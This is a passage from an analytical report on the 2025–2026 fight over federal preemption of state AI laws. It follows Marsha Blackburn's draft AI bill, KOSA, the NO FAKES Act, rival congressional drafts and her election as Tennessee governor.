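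A savings clause at the end provided that nothing in the act would preempt any "generally applicable law", such as the common law, even if that law addressed AI. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) warns that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means and that courts would probably disagree too. It cites the ELVIS Act as a law that a court could classify either way.

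The December summary said that federal law would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas, which left the ELVIS Act in doubt. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the March draft exempted existing state laws, as well as laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The ELVIS Act, a 2024 law, would very likely qualify, without facing the burden test that had threatened it under the Blackburn-Cruz deal. States without such a law would have much less room to pass one. Blackburn's private offer to Cruz in June had also favoured states that acted early.

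Colorado's AI Act is a harder case because it singles out AI, so it would probably not count as generally applicable. Colorado was already rewriting the act in the spring of 2026, as lawsnap noted in *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple*, but the 2024 version shows how the draft would work. A state law that falls outside the savings clause still stands unless another part of the federal act overrides it, and none of the clauses above was aimed at state rules on discrimination by algorithms. A company could argue that Colorado's rules obstructed Congress's goal of a single rulebook, but that argument would be hard to win because two titles of the same act allowed states to go further than Congress.

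Trump had cited the Colorado law in his order as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. Blackburn said she was putting that order into law, but her draft would probably have left the Colorado law in force. Barnes & Thornburg advised clients not to assume that they could end their state compliance programmes.

### Whether Blackburn reversed herself

In July 2025 Blackburn had argued that states were free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. Her draft was consistent with that condition, since it contained both bills and overrode less state law than her argument would have allowed.

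Her opinion of the state laws changed. In July she saw them as experiments from which Congress could learn. In her office's December press release, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she blamed a "patchwork of state laws" for having "hindered AI innovation". The tech-aligned camp made the same complaint. She gave no example of a law that had hindered innovation. Colorado had postponed its act until June 2026, so any harm from it so far could only have come from companies preparing for it. The state experiments had also had little time to produce results.

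Her support for Trump's order is harder to reconcile with her July argument, because the order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of funds before Congress had acted. Blackburn praised Trump for asking Congress to pass federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty", and repeated the line in March in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither release mentioned the lawsuits. Had she held strictly to her July argument, she would have welcomed the request to Congress but objected to the task force.

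So Blackburn's statements had moved closer to the tech-aligned camp than her draft bill had. One likely reason is that she wanted Trump's support for the bill. A source quoted in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) said she had worked on the draft with the White House and expected further negotiation.

The populist camp's best-known campaigners did not treat her as a defector. Bannon, who had just dismissed Trump's order, credited her with defeating the "AI amnesty push" in the summer and welcomed "an enforceable federal standard". Davis now wanted to "end the 50-state patchwork" with a "single, constitutional framework". They had fought preemption that put no duties on technology companies, but were willing to accept it once it included such duties.

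That evidence is limited, partly because Bannon and Davis endorsed a summary before anyone outside had seen the text. Davis also praised the bill for carrying out Trump's policy of stopping state "algorithmic discrimination" mandates, which the March draft did not clearly do. Blackburn's office still reprinted his endorsement in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* after the draft came out. Davis separately praised the bill, in the Article III Project's *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, for making companies get artists' consent before training AI on their work, and attacked "Big Tech-funded front groups". Bannon and Davis also do not speak for the governors. Sanders and her colleagues had refused to give up laws they had signed in exchange for federal rules that nobody had written, and a written bill answers only part of that complaint.

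### Objections to the draft

Business lawyers mostly objected to the duties the bill imposed. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Loring and Ryan (2026) examined the December version and described a gap between its "stated deregulatory purpose and its actual regulatory density", in a passage reprinted by the National Law Review. They also asked who would carry out the bias audits and whether a later administration could turn them against its opponents. Conservatives had reason to take the second question seriously, because a Democratic administration would inherit the power to supervise audits for political bias.

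Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) reasonably called the chatbot duty vague. KOSA lists the harms that platforms must guard against, but the chatbot title does not define "harms" and leaves the Federal Trade Commission to write minimum safeguards. It also lets state attorneys general sue a "covered platform", although the duty falls on developers. Congress could fix these problems before passing the bill, but a company could not yet tell from the text what it would have to do.

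Free-market critics disliked the approach itself. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Profile in Cowardice*, called Blackburn's proposals "excessively timid" and compared them to Europe's. The critics' best argument is that the preemption is weak. If most state laws survive, companies must follow a large new set of federal rules in addition to the state ones, instead of the promised single rulebook.

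In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn responded by pointing to her supporters, including a mother whose 16-year-old son had died after relentless online bullying and several groups that campaign for safer AI. This showed that the bill had support beyond the populist camp, but it did not address the cost. Some House members objected on free speech grounds instead. Blackburn replied, according to The Daily Signal, that recent court findings against Meta and other companies over harm to children had made a duty of care more important. KOSA's text addresses their concern more directly, since it bars governments from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' protected viewpoints and would not require platforms to stop minors from searching for content.

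Defenders of state laws objected to any federal override. House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act the same week to keep states free to pass AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. As drafted, Blackburn's bill threatened those safeguards less than its slogan suggested. The greater risk to them was that she would accept broader preemption in exchange for KOSA or the NO FAKES Act.

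The White House wanted broader preemption. On 20 March, two days after Blackburn released her draft, it published a non-binding framework for Congress. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, welcomed the shift away from executive action. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) compared the two documents. Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, but they could not regulate how companies develop AI or punish developers for what other people do with their models. The administration considered training on copyrighted material lawful but wanted the courts to decide the question, whereas Blackburn's draft would have settled it against the AI companies. Cruz received her draft before its release, but Axios could not establish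 whether he supported it.

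## Bargaining over a federal law and Blackburn's election as governor, April to December 2026

In April 2026 Blackburn accepted that there would be "additions and subtractions" to her draft and hoped Congress would pass a version by the autumn. Mitchell (2026) reported in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* that she would not give up two parts: the Senate version of KOSA, with its duty of care, and the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on chatbot age checks and AI companions.

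The White House framework made parents mainly responsible for children's safety, while Blackburn put that responsibility on companies. She also wanted states to be free to set stricter child-safety rules than the federal ones, and the White House wanted to prevent that. Daniel Cochrane, by then at the Institute for Family Studies, expected House leaders to push for broad preemption with minimal standards for children. He told Mitchell that KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Blackburn separated them from the rest of her draft. She could therefore use the two popular bills to help a national AI law through Congress, or try to pass them separately and lose some of her influence over preemption.

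### Two versions of KOSA

The House version at first fell short of what Blackburn wanted on both companies' duties and states' powers. In March the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a package that left out KOSA's duty of care and stopped states from enforcing conflicting laws. Its sponsor, committee chairman Brett Guthrie, had also first proposed the moratorium in the House. In June he reached a compromise with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, that let states pass stricter laws. Pallone called the bill, known as the KIDS Act, "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could impose their own duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The House passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June.

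The compromise gave states the freedom Blackburn wanted for them, but it still required less of companies than the Senate bill. The House's KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. The Senate bill would require them to take reasonable care to prevent harms that also include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. It would clearly cover a feed that keeps showing dieting videos to a 13-year-old. Whether the KIDS Act would cover such a feed is doubtful, although it would require controls for limiting features that encourage compulsive use.

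Blackburn continued to oppose the House bill, as did Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor. A year earlier she had said that states must be free to protect children until Congress did so properly. The KIDS Act would have let them do so, so by June her main objection was that it lacked the federal duty. She had some reason to think a weak law could be worse than none. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that social media companies would use the House bill to defend themselves against lawsuits over harm to children. A company could presumably tell a jury that it had adopted the policies Congress asked for.

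KOSA's progress in the Senate depended on Cruz, because his Commerce Committee controlled the bill. Blackburn said in April that he had "made a commitment to move KOSA forward soon". Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 August. According to Birnbaum (2026) in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, the package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots.

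Cruz had kept his promise, which was only to move the bill. Each chamber now had a child-safety bill that the other disliked. The House still stood by its version, which Blumenthal had called "dead in the Senate" before it passed, in MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

### The White House offer

In June the White House was negotiating a trade with key senators that would block state AI regulation for three years in return for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, according to an Axios report summarised in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Blackburn was leading the effort to finish the text.

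Three years was shorter than the five she and Cruz had agreed on in 2025, and one year longer than her first private offer to him. But a general block on state AI regulation would have gone much further than her March draft, which left most state laws in force.

The offer also fell short of the conditions she had set in July 2025, when she named KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a privacy law as protections that should come before states gave up their own laws. The reported package included the first two but replaced the privacy law with age verification, which usually requires collecting more personal data. The reported terms also left out federal rules on discrimination in hiring and on catastrophic risk, so states could have lost their laws on those subjects without federal rules to replace them.

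Joel Thayer, whose Digital Progress Institute had endorsed Blackburn's draft, wrote in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), an opinion article for The Daily Signal, that preemption is a bargain in which "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". By that standard, two bills and an age check were little to get in return for preempting all state AI regulation. The best argument for accepting the deal was that the preemption would expire after three years, while KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn had spent years trying to pass, would presumably remain law.

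Free-speech groups objected to the package, and two had objections to the KIDS Act that also apply to it. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the government may pursue people who use a website to do harm, but the First Amendment doesn't let it "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". This objection applies more strongly to KOSA than to the House bill, because KOSA's duty of care covers design.

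Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would ask for driving licences or face scans to identify minors, though the KIDS Act did not explicitly require it. The White House package would have made age checks an explicit aim, and a site can't identify its minors without checking adults too. The court findings that Blackburn cited against Meta support her claim that there is a problem, but they don't settle whether the Constitution allows this remedy.

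### The NO FAKES Act and future state laws

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June and sent it to the full Senate. According to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, the bill would hold liable anyone who distributed an unauthorised digital replica of a person's voice or likeness, and any platform that hosted a replica it knew was unauthorised. The bill excluded some replicas on First Amendment grounds, exempted libraries and archives, and added a counter-notice procedure to protect users' speech.

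It would also preempt future state laws on digital replicas, so the ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, should survive. But if someone found a new way to exploit a singer's voice that neither law covered, Tennessee might have to wait for Congress. In July 2025 Blackburn had praised states because they could respond to new problems faster than Congress.

Her bill is still defensible. A cloned song can reach listeners in every state at once, so a singer may gain more from a single national right than from Tennessee's freedom to improve its own law. The tech-aligned camp made much the same argument for preempting state AI laws. Blackburn accepted that argument for voices and likenesses once Congress had a strong rule to replace the state ones.

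### Rival drafts

Other members of Congress were writing bills that focused on the most powerful AI models. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would instead require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which it defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

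The draft was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Obernolte and Trahan exempted laws on use and deployment, so most state rules on deepfakes would probably have survived. Their draft would have replaced the California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models with federal standards, which state attorneys general could have enforced.

Two groups that had praised Blackburn's draft in April opposed this one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Blackburn's office had listed both groups among her supporters. Part of her coalition evidently liked her draft because it overrode so little state law, and she risked losing these groups if she accepted the White House's terms.

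By September the Senate had a rival draft too, which John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

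In 2025, Cruz had tried to block state AI regulation without imposing federal duties in return, but he was now negotiating a duty of care. Blackburn wanted the same kind of obligation for chatbots and social media, though for different dangers. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A duty limited to those risks would not have covered a teenager harmed by a chatbot, so it would not have met either of Blackburn's red lines.

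Sacks showed less sign of changing his position. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge fits the tech-aligned camp's older argument about the cost of regulation to start-ups. It does not show what Sacks thought of Cruz's talks, because Amodei also wanted a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. But the plan Sacks attacked included a government veto over new models, which Cruz was at least considering.

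### Data centres and the governor's race

Blackburn was running for governor throughout these negotiations. She won on 3 November with 45.5% of the vote, about 3 points ahead of her nearest rival. For two decades news outlets had been able to call the Tennessee governor's race within an hour of the polls closing, but the Associated Press had not yet called this one when she took the stage (Bacallao 2026, *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect*). She takes office in January 2027 as the state's first female governor.

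Blackburn's best-known advertisement, about China's economic power, showed her smashing fortune cookies. AI came into the race mostly through data centres. David Hatley, another candidate, attacked them in his first general-election advertisement (Rau, 2026, *Tennessee gubernatorial candidate Hatley bashes data centers in campaign ad*).

Blackburn wanted more computing power in Tennessee but also wanted to protect people from higher electricity bills. In a Fox Business interview broadcast on 17 September, *Democrats do not want to give GOP, Trump 'a win'* (2026), she discussed the state's more than 60 data centres, the strain on the grid and a moratorium on new data centres in the city of Gallatin. She pointed to a House-passed bill to protect ratepayers and called for more domestic energy infrastructure. In October she and Bill Hagerty, Tennessee's other senator, described how the state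 could become the country's centre of computing power. Motycka reported in *Blackburn, Hagerty Court Nuclear Power for New Data Centers* that they wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility that supplies most of the state's electricity, to expand nuclear power.

Under that plan, electricity demand could rise for years before the new supply arrives, because a nuclear plant usually takes much longer to build than a data centre. Households might pay for part of the shortfall. After the election, Blackburn promised to work with the legislature to lower the cost of living. According to *Legislation impacting Data Center expansion could be a focus* (Davis, 2026), data-centre bills could be among the first she has to consider, and a state council on AI may help shape them.

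If Blackburn wants Tennessee to lead the country in computing, she may have to decide whether cities can impose moratoriums like Gallatin's. A state can usually override a city's rules, much as Congress can override a state's. Blackburn does not appear to have said what she would do with Tennessee's existing AI laws, including the ELVIS Act.

### The state of legislation in December 2026

By early December, Congress had apparently passed neither KOSA nor a law preempting state AI laws. When the NO FAKES Act left committee in June, it still needed a vote in each chamber. Bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced, and someone other than Blackburn would have to reintroduce KOSA.

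Supporters of online safety laws put their remaining hopes in the annual defence bill, which House Republicans had tried to use for preemption a year earlier. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that an amendment to the Senate's version included a bill by Hawley and Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. In November the two senators also proposed to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration. "They slam the courthouse door shut in their faces," Hawley said of arbitration agreements. His liability bill, which Blackburn put in her draft, had also aimed to make technology companies answer to juries.

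Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in Lawfare. Congress is therefore even less likely to preempt state laws without imposing substantial federal duties, since most Democrats opposed doing so while in the minority. Strict rules are not guaranteed either, because any bill must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute.

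Trump could also keep pressing the states without Congress. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. It argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither Trump nor a federal agency could erase state AI laws. If Tennessee's legislature passes new AI bills in 2027, Blackburn will decide whether to sign them.
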